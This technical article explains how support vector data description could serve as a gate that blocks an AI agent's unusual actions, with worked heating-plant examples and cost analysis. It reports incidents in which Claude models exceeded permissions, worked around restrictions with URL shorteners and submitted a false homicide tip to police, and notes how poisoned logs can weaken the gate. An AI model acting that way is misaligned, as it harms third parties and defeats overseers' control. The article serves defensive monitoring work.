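# Using support vector data description to gate an AI agent's actions

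## What the gate has to decide

Support vector data description (SVDD) is a machine-learning method that fits a closed boundary around examples of a single class and then checks whether new items fall inside it. David Tax and Robert Duin developed it at Delft University of Technology in 1999. It is usually used to detect faults and other anomalies, but it can also check an AI agent's proposed actions. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, filling in web forms or sending settings to a machine. A gate is a check that accepts or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. A gate built on SVDD is fitted to actions that met the safety constraints and rejects any proposed action that lies too far from those actions.

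The agent observes the current state and proposes an action. Software intercepts the action before it runs and passes it to the gate with any context the gate needs, such as the web page that contains the form or the temperature of the tank. The gate converts the action and context into a list of numbers, treats that list as a point, and computes the point's distance from the centre of the examples. If the distance is within a set threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the action is blocked and the system has to do something else, even if that is only to stop.

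Anthropic already uses a related kind of gate, which it built after some of its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call (the model's request to operate other software) before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An SVDD gate would also act before the tool call runs, but it would flag anything outside a description of acceptable conduct rather than check for particular kinds of misconduct.

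No one appears to have published a test of SVDD itself as a gate on a language-model agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from power-plant scheduling, vehicle control, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and monitors that learn only from harmless agent behaviour.

### What a list of prohibitions leaves open

A recent case shows the appeal of such a gate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups a series of unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judges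 that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had given the model the task of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performing them, and one of the pages was about the homicide. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. The model's instructions barred it from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records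 and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A feasible example is a recorded action, with its context where needed, that is known to have respected the constraints. A gate that works from feasible examples blocks any action that resembles none of them, even one nobody foresaw, whereas a list of prohibitions permits whatever its writers failed to think of. In most of the October cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". The gate suits this pattern because an agent that has begun to improvise is probably no longer doing what most recorded runs do, so its next action has a fair chance of looking unusual.

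The gate has only a fair chance of catching these actions. If it received only the clicks and keystrokes, the false tip would look much like any harmless contact form, and the shortened web address would look much like any other address. The tip was serious because it was submitted on a police page, and a gate can react to that only if the page is part of its input.

### Learning from one class

SVDD is a method for one-class classification, also known as novelty detection or outlier detection. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of two or more classes and places a boundary between them. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) compares ordinary and one-class classifiers using apples and pears, each described by two measurements such as width and weight. An ordinary classifier finds a line that separates the apples from the pears. It must give one of these two labels even to an odd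 apple whose measurements are far from those of all the other fruit, and in Tax's example it labels the apple a pear. A one-class classifier learns only from examples of one class, called the target class, which here is all the normal fruit. It draws a closed boundary around that fruit, so it can reject the odd apple. It aims to accept as many target objects as possible while keeping the chance of accepting anything else small.

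SVDD can be trained on normal examples alone, which is useful when examples of failure are hard to collect. Machine monitoring is a good example, and *Support vector data description applied to machine vibration analysis* (Tax, Ypma and Duin, 1999) used SVDD for it in the year the method was invented. Hours of vibration from a healthy pump are easy to record. To collect examples of failure, an engineer would have to damage pumps in every way they could think of, and would still miss the failures nobody had imagined. The operator of an AI agent is in a similar position. Each task that ends well leaves a log of actions, but disasters are rare, and staging them on live systems would cause the harm that the gate is meant to prevent.

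The comparison with pumps makes an agent's log look slightly more reliable than it is. An agent's behaviour is easy to record, but it is harder to know that the behaviour was feasible. A pump that sounds healthy and keeps running for another month was very likely healthy, whereas an agent's run can end without complaint and still contain an action that nobody would have approved. The Philadelphia tip was in the police website's records from July to October before anyone connected it with an AI model. An operator who collected feasible examples in August from runs without reported incidents could have included it.

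*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (December 2025) surveys recent refinements of SVDD and the closely related one-class support vector machine. According to the review, these methods are attractive because they draw an explicit boundary around normal data without strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. The operator of a gate therefore doesn't have to assume that feasible actions follow a bell curve.

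A classifier's boundary is easier to place, however, when there are examples on both sides of it. Tax and Duin (2001) point out that data from one class support only one side, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. For a gate, the unsafe actions lie on the side without examples.

### Three sets and four outcomes

Suppose a heating plant chooses its heat output in two periods, p1 and p2. Neither can be negative, and the plant's heat store limits their sum to 2. An action is a schedule (p1, p2), which is a point in a plane. The schedule (1, 0.5) is safe, but (1.5, 1.5) is unsafe, even though an output of 1.5 is acceptable in either period if the other stays at 0.5 or below. A rule that checked each period separately and allowed any output from 0 to 2 would accept a square of area 4, half of it unsafe.

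Anyone who knew the constraint could test whether p1 + p2 exceeds 2 and wouldn't need SVDD. The method is for cases in which nobody can write down the whole constraint. The gate in the example therefore relies on logged schedules, and the formula is used only to check its decisions.

Three sets of schedules now need separate names.

- The *recorded examples* are the feasible schedules in the log. There are finitely many of them, and if the log is right, all of them are safe.
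- The *learned region* contains every schedule that the fitted boundary accepts. Its shape depends on the examples and also on the settings of the method.
- The *safe set* contains every schedule that truly respects the constraints in the given state, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Here it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has an area of 2.

The safe set depends on the state. If the store started the day with less room, so that the limit fell from 2 to 1, the same schedule (1, 0.5) would become unsafe. A gate therefore needs the context as well as the action. The plant's limit is 2 below unless stated otherwise.

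Each proposed action is either safe or unsafe, and the gate either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is safe** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Action is unsafe** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

A false acceptance is an unsafe action that the gate lets through, and a false rejection is a safe action that it blocks. The literature often calls one of these a "false positive", but which one depends on which class is treated as positive. In anomaly detection a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false rejection. Anthropic uses the term in this sense when it reports that human reviewers dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives and so left flawed ones in use. Other work treats "feasible" as the positive class, which makes a false positive a false acceptance. The false-positive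 rates in two papers can therefore measure opposite errors. Tax avoids this ambiguity by reporting the fraction of target objects rejected and the fraction of outliers accepted.

A false rejection wastes time and leaves work unfinished, and if there are many of them, people will be tempted to switch the gate off. The harm from a false acceptance is whatever the action destroys. Either error is easy to eliminate alone, so a figure for one means little without a figure for the other. A gate that rejects everything, for example, never makes a false acceptance. Anthropic came close to that policy after the October findings, when it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This stops false tips to the police, but it also blocks every legitimate use of the web in those tests.

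False rejections are also easier to measure than false acceptances. An operator can estimate false rejections by setting aside some feasible examples, fitting the boundary to the rest and counting how many of the held-out examples the gate blocks. To estimate false acceptances, the operator needs examples of unsafe actions, and the one-class method was chosen because those are scarce.

### When does familiar mean safe?

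SVDD uses the log to learn which actions are familiar. Familiarity is different from safety, so the gate's value depends on how closely the two overlap. The gate accepts no unsafe actions if the learned region lies inside the safe set, and it rejects no safe actions if the safe set lies inside the learned region. A list of feasible examples does not guarantee either condition.

Two possible logs for the heating plant lead to very different gates. Suppose first that a cautious operator always ran the plant at about 0.6 in each period, and that the boundary is a circle of radius 0.3 around the point (0.6, 0.6). The circle lies within the triangle, so every schedule the gate admits is safe. But the circle's area is only 0.28, about 14% of the safe set, so the gate refuses the other 86% of safe schedules.

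Now suppose the log holds just three schedules, all feasible, at the corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest circle around them has its centre at (1, 1) and a radius of about 1.41. It covers the entire safe set, so there are no false rejections. But half of the circle lies beyond the line p1 + p2 = 2, where every schedule overloads the store, and that half has an area of 3.14, more than the whole safe set. The schedule (1.5, 1.5) has a total of 3 but lies only 0.71 from the centre, half as far as the recorded schedules, so judged by distance from the centre, it is more typical of feasible behaviour than they are.

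SVDD can fit much more detailed shapes than a circle, and with a richer log the learned region can come close to the triangle, but part of the difficulty remains. Learning from examples relies on what Tax calls the continuity assumption, that two objects near each other in the space of measurements should also resemble each other in real life. The schedules (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) are alike in nearly every respect, yet the first is within the store's limit and the second exceeds it. An action grows less familiar gradually as it moves away from the examples, but it can become unsafe as soon as it crosses a line, and feasible examples on one side of that line are not enough to locate it.

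How much this matters depends on what the agent proposes. If the agent imitates the cautious operator, its schedules will cluster around (0.6, 0.6), and the small circle will rarely reject them, even though it excludes other safe schedules. If the agent instead looks for the most profitable schedule, and heat sells for 3 per unit in the first period and 2 in the second, the best safe schedule is (2, 0), which puts all the output into the first period and uses up the store's limit. The small circle rejects this schedule because it is on a corner of the safe set, far from anything the cautious operator logged.

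## How SVDD computes the boundary

The circle around the three corner schedules is the simplest case of SVDD. The method finds the smallest sphere that holds the recorded examples, and a kernel function lets the boundary take other shapes. Tax and Duin described both parts in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999) and gave a fuller account in 2004.

### The smallest sphere

Each of the N examples is a point xᵢ, which for the heating plant is a pair (p1, p2). The sphere has a centre a and a radius R. One bad record can badly stretch a sphere that has to hold every example, so Tax and Duin let examples lie outside at a price. Each example has a slack ξᵢ. The slack is zero if the example is inside the sphere, and otherwise it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The fit solves this problem:

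minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The operator chooses C, the weight on slack in the objective. A higher C produces a larger sphere that includes more of the remote examples.

Slack compares squared distances, so it differs from an example's actual distance outside the sphere. An example at distance 3 from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 is 2 units outside but has a slack of 8. Pauwels and Ambekar (2011) argue in *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection* that these slacks have no clear geometric meaning, and they propose another definition that makes the boundary tighter when the data contain outliers. Most users of SVDD have kept the original definition.

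### From the sphere to weights on the examples

A computer could search for a and R directly. It is more useful to turn the problem into one about weights on the examples, because that version also works with kernels. The first step is to write down the Lagrangian, which folds the constraints into the quantity to be minimised by giving each one a multiplier, αᵢ or γᵢ, that cannot be negative:

L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ (R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σ γᵢ ξᵢ

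At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to R², a and each ξᵢ are zero, which gives three conditions:

- Σ αᵢ = 1
- a = Σ αᵢ xᵢ
- αᵢ + γᵢ = C, so αᵢ lies between 0 and C

The multipliers αᵢ are therefore weights that sum to 1, and the centre is the weighted average of the examples. Putting these conditions back into L removes the radius and the slacks and leaves what mathematicians call the dual problem:

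maximise Σ αᵢ (xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the inner product, which for two schedules is the product of their first outputs plus the product of their second outputs. The quantity to maximise is the weighted variance of the examples, so the weight goes to the outermost examples, where it increases the variance most.

An example's weight also shows where it lies relative to the sphere. Every example strictly inside the sphere has weight zero, and every example outside has weight C. An example with a weight strictly between 0 and C lies exactly on the surface, so its distance from the centre is R. The examples with non-zero weight are the support vectors, and refitting on them alone would produce the same boundary.

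The plant's three feasible schedules, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), have weights w1, w2 and w3, and C is set to 1 so that no example has to stay outside the circle. All the inner products are zero except those of (2, 0) and (0, 2) with themselves, which are 4. The dual problem is therefore to maximise 4(w2 + w3) − 4(w2² + w3²). The maximum is at w2 = w3 = ½, so w1 = 0. These weights give the same circle as before, with centre (1, 1) and radius √2 (about 1.41). The schedule (0, 0) lies on the circle too, but its weight is zero, so removing it would not change the circle. The circle even includes (1.9, 1.9), whose total of 3.8 is nearly twice what the store can take.

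Tax and Duin's derivation had a gap because they took the derivative with respect to R rather than R². This gives R(1 − Σ αᵢ) = 0, which does not force the weights to sum to 1 if R is zero. In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin closed the gap by treating R² as a single variable, as above. The problem is then convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a false optimum, and they proved that the dual gives the right answer whenever C is greater than 1/N.

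### What C does to outliers

C is the maximum weight an example can have. Each example outside the sphere has weight C and the weights sum to 1, so at most 1/C examples can be outside. Many papers therefore write C as 1/(νN), where ν is the largest fraction of the N examples that the sphere may leave out. In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) fitted SVDD to 5,000 simulated radar signals that contained only noise and clutter. They set ν to 0.01, so C was 0.02 and at most 50 signals could fall outside.

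The cap also limits the damage from a bad record. With C = 0.02, one unsafe action that slipped into the log gets at most 2% of the weight in the centre, however far it is from the other examples. But the fit leaves out the examples farthest from the centre, whether or not they are unsafe, so it may exclude rare actions that were perfectly safe. A bad record that looks ordinary stays inside the boundary, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would if the gate's input left out the web page.

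C stops working as a trade-off at extreme values. Chang and colleagues show that every value above 1 gives the same sphere, the one that holds all N examples. For any value below 1/N, the radius collapses to zero, and the gate rejects every action that does not coincide with the centre. They studied the question partly because users of their SVDD software had run into trouble with such values. An operator can easily cause this collapse by refitting a gate to fewer examples without changing C. A setting of C = 0.01 works on a log of 1,000 actions, but if the operator refits the gate to the 80 most recent actions, 1/N rises to 0.0125 and the gate blocks everything.

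Even a sensible C can allow more than one optimal radius. This happens when every weight is either 0 or C, so that no example has to lie exactly on the surface. Wang, Chung and Wang (2011), in *Theoretical analysis for solution of support vector data description*, worked out when the radius is not unique and how to compute one in that case. Chang and colleagues give a small example with four points on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and C = ½. The centre is 0. At a radius of 1, the quantity being minimised is 1 + ½(3 + 3) = 4, and it is also 4 at a radius of 2 and at every radius in between. Two programs could therefore fit the same log with the same settings and disagree about an action at 1.5. Chang and colleagues take the midpoint of the possible values of R², here 2.5, which gives a radius of 1.58. Pinsolle and colleagues instead ignore R and set the threshold on separate data to give a chosen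 rate of false alarms.

### Replacing inner products with a kernel

A sphere is a poor description of most sets of feasible actions. To test a new action z against the sphere, the gate computes its squared distance from the centre:

‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σ αᵢ (z·xᵢ) + Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

Actions appear in this formula and in the dual only inside inner products. A kernel K(x, y) measures the similarity of two items and equals their inner product in another space, called the feature space. If K replaces every inner product, the same calculation fits a sphere in the feature space without computing coordinates there. In the original space, the surface of that sphere can be one curved outline or several separate ones.

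Tax and Duin recommend the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−d²/s²), where d is the distance between the two items and s is the kernel width. The similarity is 1 for identical actions, 0.37 for actions a distance s apart and 0.02 at twice that distance. With any kernel, the gate accepts z if

K(z, z) − 2 Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

With the Gaussian kernel K(z, z) is always 1, and the double sum does not depend on z. The test then reduces to

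Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) ≥ θ, where θ = ½ (1 + Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − R²).

The left side is the weighted average of the new action's similarity to the support vectors. The gate accepts the action if this score reaches the threshold θ.

The boundary for the plant's three schedules can again be computed by hand. Let k = exp(−4/s²), the similarity of (0, 0) to each of the other two. The similarity of (2, 0) to (0, 2) is k², because the squared distance between them is 8 instead of 4. All three schedules lie on the boundary, so they must have the same score. Solving for the weights gives (1 − k)/(3 − k) for (0, 0) and 1/(3 − k) for each of the others, and the threshold is (1 + k)/(3 − k).

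For s = 2, the weights are 0.24, 0.38 and 0.38, and the threshold is 0.520. For s = 1, all three weights are close to a third, and the threshold is 0.342. The table compares the two gates with the plain sphere on four schedules.

| Schedule | Plain sphere (distance, limit 1.41) | s = 2 (score, threshold 0.520) | s = 1 (score, threshold 0.342) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), total 1, safe | 0.71, accepts | 0.619, accepts | 0.255, rejects |
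| (1.2, 1.2), total 2.4, unsafe | 0.28, accepts | 0.569, accepts | 0.102, rejects |
| (1.5, 1.5), total 3, unsafe | 0.71, accepts | 0.485, rejects | 0.059, rejects |
| (1.9, 1.9), total 3.8, unsafe | 1.27, accepts | 0.347, rejects | 0.018, rejects |

The gate with s = 2 is much better than the sphere. It still accepts the whole triangle of safe schedules, and the area of unsafe schedules it accepts falls from 3.14 to about 1.2. But its boundary bulges past the line p1 + p2 = 2, reaching about (1.39, 1.39) along the diagonal. With s = 1 the bulge disappears, but the gate also rejects nearly all the safe schedules, including (0.5, 0.5), which uses half the store's limit. It accepts only three tiny regions next to the recorded schedules, the largest about 0.12 across.

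No kernel width recovers the triangle from these three examples. As the width s grows, k approaches 1, the weights approach 0, ½ and ½, and the boundary approaches the plain circle. As s shrinks, the weights become equal and the learned region shrinks towards the examples. The operator has to choose a width between these extremes without knowing where the triangle's edge is. Englhardt, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient SVDD sampling with approximation guarantees for the decision boundary*, note that there is no established way to set C or the width, only many rules of thumb. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* lists sensitivity to such settings among the method's persistent problems.

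Tax and Duin suggest using the share of examples that are support vectors to choose the kernel width. Removing any other example doesn't move the boundary, but removing a support vector can shrink the boundary enough to exclude that example. The share is therefore an estimate of how often the gate will reject feasible actions like those in the log. If it is too high, they widen the kernel. In the plant example, all three schedules are support vectors at both widths, and the resulting estimate of 100% mainly shows that three examples are far too few.

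The Gaussian version of SVDD also responds to how common an action is. When s is very small, the score is the average of N identical Gaussians, one centred on each example, which is a standard estimate of how densely the examples lie around a point. Englhardt and colleagues rely on a more general result that Régis Vert and Jean-Philippe Vert proved in 2006. Under this result, the learned region approaches the set of points where the density of examples exceeds some level as the log grows. A safe action that the operator takes once a year can therefore fall outside the boundary for the same reason as an unsafe action that nobody has ever taken.

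### Why the gate rejects every distant action

With a Gaussian kernel, the gate is guaranteed to reject every action that is far enough from all the examples, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Let D be the distance from a new action z to the nearest support vector. No similarity between z and a support vector can then exceed exp(−D²/s²). The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the score, being a weighted average of these similarities, cannot exceed exp(−D²/s²) either. This bound tends to zero as D grows. The threshold, however, stays where it is, and it is greater than zero, because it equals the score of an example on the boundary and every term in that score is positive. (If no example lies exactly on the boundary, the threshold is at least the score of some support vector, which is also positive.) Beyond a certain distance the score must therefore fall below the threshold.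 Solving exp(−D²/s²) < θ shows that the gate rejects z whenever

D > s √(ln(1/θ)).

For the plant, this distance is 1.62 when s = 2 and 1.04 when s = 1. Any schedule farther than this from all three recorded schedules, in any direction, fails the test.

An ordinary two-class classifier gives no such guarantee, which is why the one in Tax's example could call the odd apple a pear.

The guarantee covers only what the list of numbers records, and it does not help near the examples, such as at (1.2, 1.2). The score is also a poor measure of how strange a distant action is. Far from the examples, all similarities are almost zero, so a very odd action and an absurd one both score close to zero.

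### Adding known unsafe actions

An operator who has a few examples of unsafe actions can use them to help set the boundary. Tax and Duin's 2004 paper adds a constraint that each such example should lie outside the sphere. As with feasible examples, a slack allows violations and a penalty discourages them, but the penalty can be different. The centre is then the weighted sum of the feasible support vectors minus the weighted sum of the unsafe ones, and the signed weights still sum to 1. An action's score therefore falls if it resembles a known unsafe action.

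Suppose the plant's operator learns that (1.2, 1.2) overloaded the store and adds it to the fit with s = 2. The weights become 0.255 for (0, 0), 0.439 for each of the other feasible schedules and −0.133 for the unsafe one, and the threshold becomes 0.513. The boundary now runs through (1.2, 1.2). The gate rejects (1.3, 1.3), which scores 0.486 and would have passed before. But adding one incident corrects the boundary mainly near that incident, so the gate still accepts (1.8, 0.5), which scores 0.519 and has an unsafe total of 2.3.

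Another problem is that the boundary runs through a known unsafe action, so an almost identical action could pass. Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, use a variant that leaves a gap. Normal examples have to lie within a squared distance of r² − ρ² from the centre and anomalous ones beyond r² + ρ², and the fit rewards a larger ρ. They also train a neural network to describe the images, alternating between refitting the boundary and adjusting the network, and report consistent improvements over their baseline on standard image sets. Those tests treat one category of image as normal and all the others as anomalous, so anomalies are easy to collect, but the operator of a gate may have only a few examples of unsafe actions, each from a different kind of accident.

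### When the one-class support vector machine gives the same boundary

Many researchers use the one-class support vector machine instead of SVDD. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published it in 2001. It looks for a flat surface in the feature space that separates the examples from the origin, with as large a distance from the origin as possible. Its dual problem is

minimise ½ Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

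subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

The one-class support vector machine has the same constraints as SVDD, but the SVDD dual has one extra term, Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ). If the kernel value K(x, x) is the same for every x, this term is constant, because the weights αᵢ sum to 1. Maximising a constant minus the double sum is equivalent to minimising half the double sum, so both methods find the same weights. The one-class machine accepts an action z when Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) reaches a threshold. Both methods set that threshold at the score of an example on the boundary, so they learn the same region.

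The same result follows from the geometry. If K(x, x) is always 1, every action lies on the unit sphere centered at the origin of the feature space. A hyperplane that cuts through this sphere can mark off the same cap as a smaller sphere that intersects it.

The condition holds for the Gaussian kernel, where K(x, x) = 1, and for any other kernel that depends only on the difference between two items. It also holds for plain inner products if the operator first scales every list of numbers to length 1, as is common with numerical descriptions of text. Results for a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel therefore also apply to SVDD, provided that C, the kernel width and the threshold rule match.

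Without the condition, SVDD and the one-class machine can differ completely. With plain inner products and the plant's unscaled schedules, the one-class machine puts all its weight on (0, 0), the origin. Every schedule then scores 0 against a threshold of 0, so the gate accepts everything, whereas SVDD still produces its circle.

### The cost of fitting and checking

Checking an action takes little computation. The gate computes the action's similarity to each support vector, multiplies each similarity by that vector's weight and adds up the results. The double sum and the radius are the same for every action, so the program can compute them once and store them, as Chang and colleagues point out. With 1,000 support vectors and actions described by 500 numbers, a check takes about half a million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do these in roughly a millisecond, and a language model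 needs far more computation to propose the action.

Fitting takes a lot of memory and time. The solver needs the similarity of every pair of examples, so a log of 50,000 actions gives 2.5 billion similarities, or about 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Englhardt and colleagues put the solving time for N examples on the order of N³, so doubling the log multiplies the time by eight. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) cites the computation needed for fitting and the memory needed for support vectors as reasons to replace the kernel with a neural network that learns the description itself. The operator of a gate has to repeat the fitting as the log grows.

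One remedy is to approximate the kernel. Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo compare seven ways of doing this. The Nyström method computes similarities to a small set of landmark examples and estimates the rest from those. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a sum of a fixed number of randomly chosen waves. This sum does not fade to zero with distance, and it returns almost to its starting value at some very distant points, so the proof that the gate rejects every distant action fails for this approximation. With many waves, these points are extremely far away, and an operator can rule them out by limiting the range of each input number before the check.

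Another remedy is to fit SVDD to a small sample of the log. Only the support vectors determine the boundary, so many sampling methods keep only the examples estimated to lie near it. Englhardt and colleagues show that without examples in the interior, the boundary can break up and leave gaps where the full log would have given one connected region. The plant with s = 1 is an extreme case. If the full log had covered the whole triangle and a sampler had kept only its corners, the gate would reject (0.5, 0.5), although the log contained many schedules like it.

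RAPID, a method by Englhardt and colleagues, removes examples from where they are most crowded. It first computes the density at each example, which is the sum of its similarities to all the others, and sets aside the least dense examples as presumed outliers, in a proportion that the operator chooses. It then repeatedly removes the densest remaining example and updates the densities. It stops before any removed example would be in a sparser place than the sparsest example still in the sample. The remaining examples cover the same region thinly and almost evenly. RAPID's running time grows with the square of the number of examples, and it needs no settings beyond those of SVDD. They prove that the sample keeps the original boundary if the kernel is narrow enough and the densest and sparsest places are far apart.

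In tests on 23 real data sets with between 80 and 49,534 entries, none of eight other sampling methods gave better detection than RAPID, whose median sample had 18 examples, or 4% of the data. On large data sets, RAPID cut fitting time from over an hour to a few seconds. On one of the two largest sets, it took 46 seconds to choose about one example in 2,000, and fitting SVDD to them took another 0.02 seconds. Two of the other methods kept nearly a fifth of that set, and fitting SVDD to their samples took more than an hour.

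On average, SVDD fitted to RAPID's samples detected outliers as well as SVDD fitted to all the data, where fitting all the data was practical, but that standard was low. Englhardt and colleagues measure detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. RAPID's median score was 0.14, and it scored 0.04 and 0.45 on the two largest data sets. These data sets mix unlabelled outliers into the training data, which makes them harder than a log that someone has checked, and they contain no agent actions. Still, the low scores mean that sampling can closely reproduce an SVDD boundary with little computation even when that boundary is poor.

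An operator with a checked log should also set RAPID's presumed share of outliers to zero. Otherwise, RAPID would set aside sparse examples as outliers. In a checked log, these would be the rarest feasible actions, and without them the gate would falsely reject similar ones.

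## Choosing the examples and describing actions as numbers

Before fitting SVDD, the operator has to decide which recorded actions count as feasible examples and which numbers describe each action. Fitting cannot correct a mistake in either choice. An unsafe action labelled as feasible may end up inside the boundary. If the numbers leave out the fact that makes an action unsafe, no boundary can reflect that fact.

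### Who certifies the examples

Some constraints are easy to check afterwards. The heating plant's operator can put a gauge on the store and keep only the schedules under which the store stayed below its limit. Most constraints on a language-model agent can't be measured this way, so a person has to judge each action in context. Human inspectors on production lines can miss up to 25% of some types of defect, according to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of industrial image inspection. A second reviewer would cut a 25% miss rate to about 6% if the two made independent mistakes, but both are likely to miss the same subtle cases.

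Some bad records will therefore get through. Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) note in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that training sets presumed clean often contain anomalies. *IMPACT* (2026) explains, for time series, that a detector trained on such data tends to treat similar anomalies as normal. One reviewer's mistake can thus lead the detector to accept many similar bad actions.

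Anomalous examples in the training data harm some detectors much more than others. The following results are for detectors other than SVDD. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* replaced 16% of the normal training images with defective ones, and the best detector's AUROC fell only from 0.892 to 0.847. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous item as stranger than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) mixed 12% of attacks into normal network traffic. The F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, dropped from 93.8% to 40.7% for one detector and to 69.9% for another, but fell much less for two others.

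In SVDD itself, the limit C on each example's weight also limits how many examples can lie outside the sphere. If the operator sets C to 0.1, at most 10 can. If the log contains 11 identical copies of an action, they must all lie inside the sphere or on its boundary, because they are the same point and cannot all be outside. A gate that uses the sphere's radius as its threshold will therefore always accept that action.

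An operator can use this rule to admit rare but legitimate actions, such as an emergency schedule that the plant runs once a year. If an engineer confirms that the schedule is safe, the operator can enter it 11 times. But the rule works just as well for mistakes. An agent that repeats the same unsafe action 11 times, each time unnoticed, has made it permanently acceptable. Before fitting, reviewers should therefore look hardest at the actions that recur most often, since one judgement there settles many records. (An attacker who plants bad examples on purpose can exploit the same rule.)

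### Logs and simulators

A log of past behaviour contains the actions the agent or its predecessor chose, in proportion to how often it chose them. If a cautious operator ran the plant, nearly all the examples are near (0.6, 0.6), and ten more years of logging would add few examples elsewhere.

A simulator can produce examples that nobody has tried. *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues, 2026) used 20 years of simulated hourly data for the European grid. A solver computed each power plant's output subject to limits on its power and its total annual production, so every normal record respects those limits without anyone having to review it. A record may still break a rule that the simulator's designers left out.

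Sampling from a simulator requires care. For the heating plant, the simplest method draws random schedules with every output between 0 and 2 and keeps those whose total is at most 2. Half of the schedules pass when there are two periods, but the share falls to 1/n! for n periods. For 24 hourly periods, that is about one in 6 × 10²³, so the program would practically never find a feasible example.

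Even a sampler that draws evenly from the 24-period safe set would miss important regions. Only about one in 700,000 of its schedules would put more than half of the store's limit into a single hour. Yet an agent looking for profit will propose such a schedule when heat sells for far more in one hour than in the others. The operator can fill this gap by making up many price lists, solving for the most profitable safe schedule under each, and adding the results to the examples.

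If the simulator can check a proposed action quickly, the operator should use it as the gate instead of SVDD. A learned boundary is useful when the simulator is too slow to run before every action or needs information that is not available in time.

### Adding the state and the recent past

Suppose the log contains the schedule (1, 0.5) from a day when the store had room for 2 units. The agent proposes the same schedule on 100 later days. The store has room for 2 units on 80 of those days but only 1 on the other 20, so the schedule overloads it on those 20 days. A gate that receives only the schedule computes the same score every day, so it must either accept every time and make 20 false acceptances or reject every time and make 80 false rejections. Changing the kernel, width or threshold can only exchange one kind of error for the other.

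Adding the room in the store as a third number turns the two cases into different points, (1, 0.5, 2) and (1, 0.5, 1), so a boundary can pass between them. The log then needs more examples, because it has to cover combinations of schedules and states rather than schedules alone.

Sometimes the gate's input must include a window of recent actions and their results as well as the current state. For example, a shortened web address, like those in Anthropic's October report, becomes suspicious when the web-fetching tool has just refused the full address.

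Gillioz and colleagues measured how much context matters, using data from 33 power plants in Switzerland, Spain and Germany. They trained nine algorithms separately for each plant. To create anomalies, they altered 10% of the hourly readings, replacing a reading with full output if the plant was running at less than half its capacity and with zero if it was running at more than half. Both values are normal for the plant at other times, so a detector can recognize them as false only by using data from the rest of the grid or the plant's recent history.

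Seven of the algorithms learned from labelled examples of normal and altered readings. The comparison weighted a missed anomaly four times as heavily as a false alarm. Neural networks and boosted decision trees did best. One of the networks missed fewer than 5% of the anomalies, with false alarms in up to 12% of cases. Support vector machines did much worse, and a method that copies the label of the most similar past readings did worse than a crude statistical baseline. Gillioz and colleagues attribute the gap to the anomalies being contextual, since normal and altered readings mostly occupy the same region.

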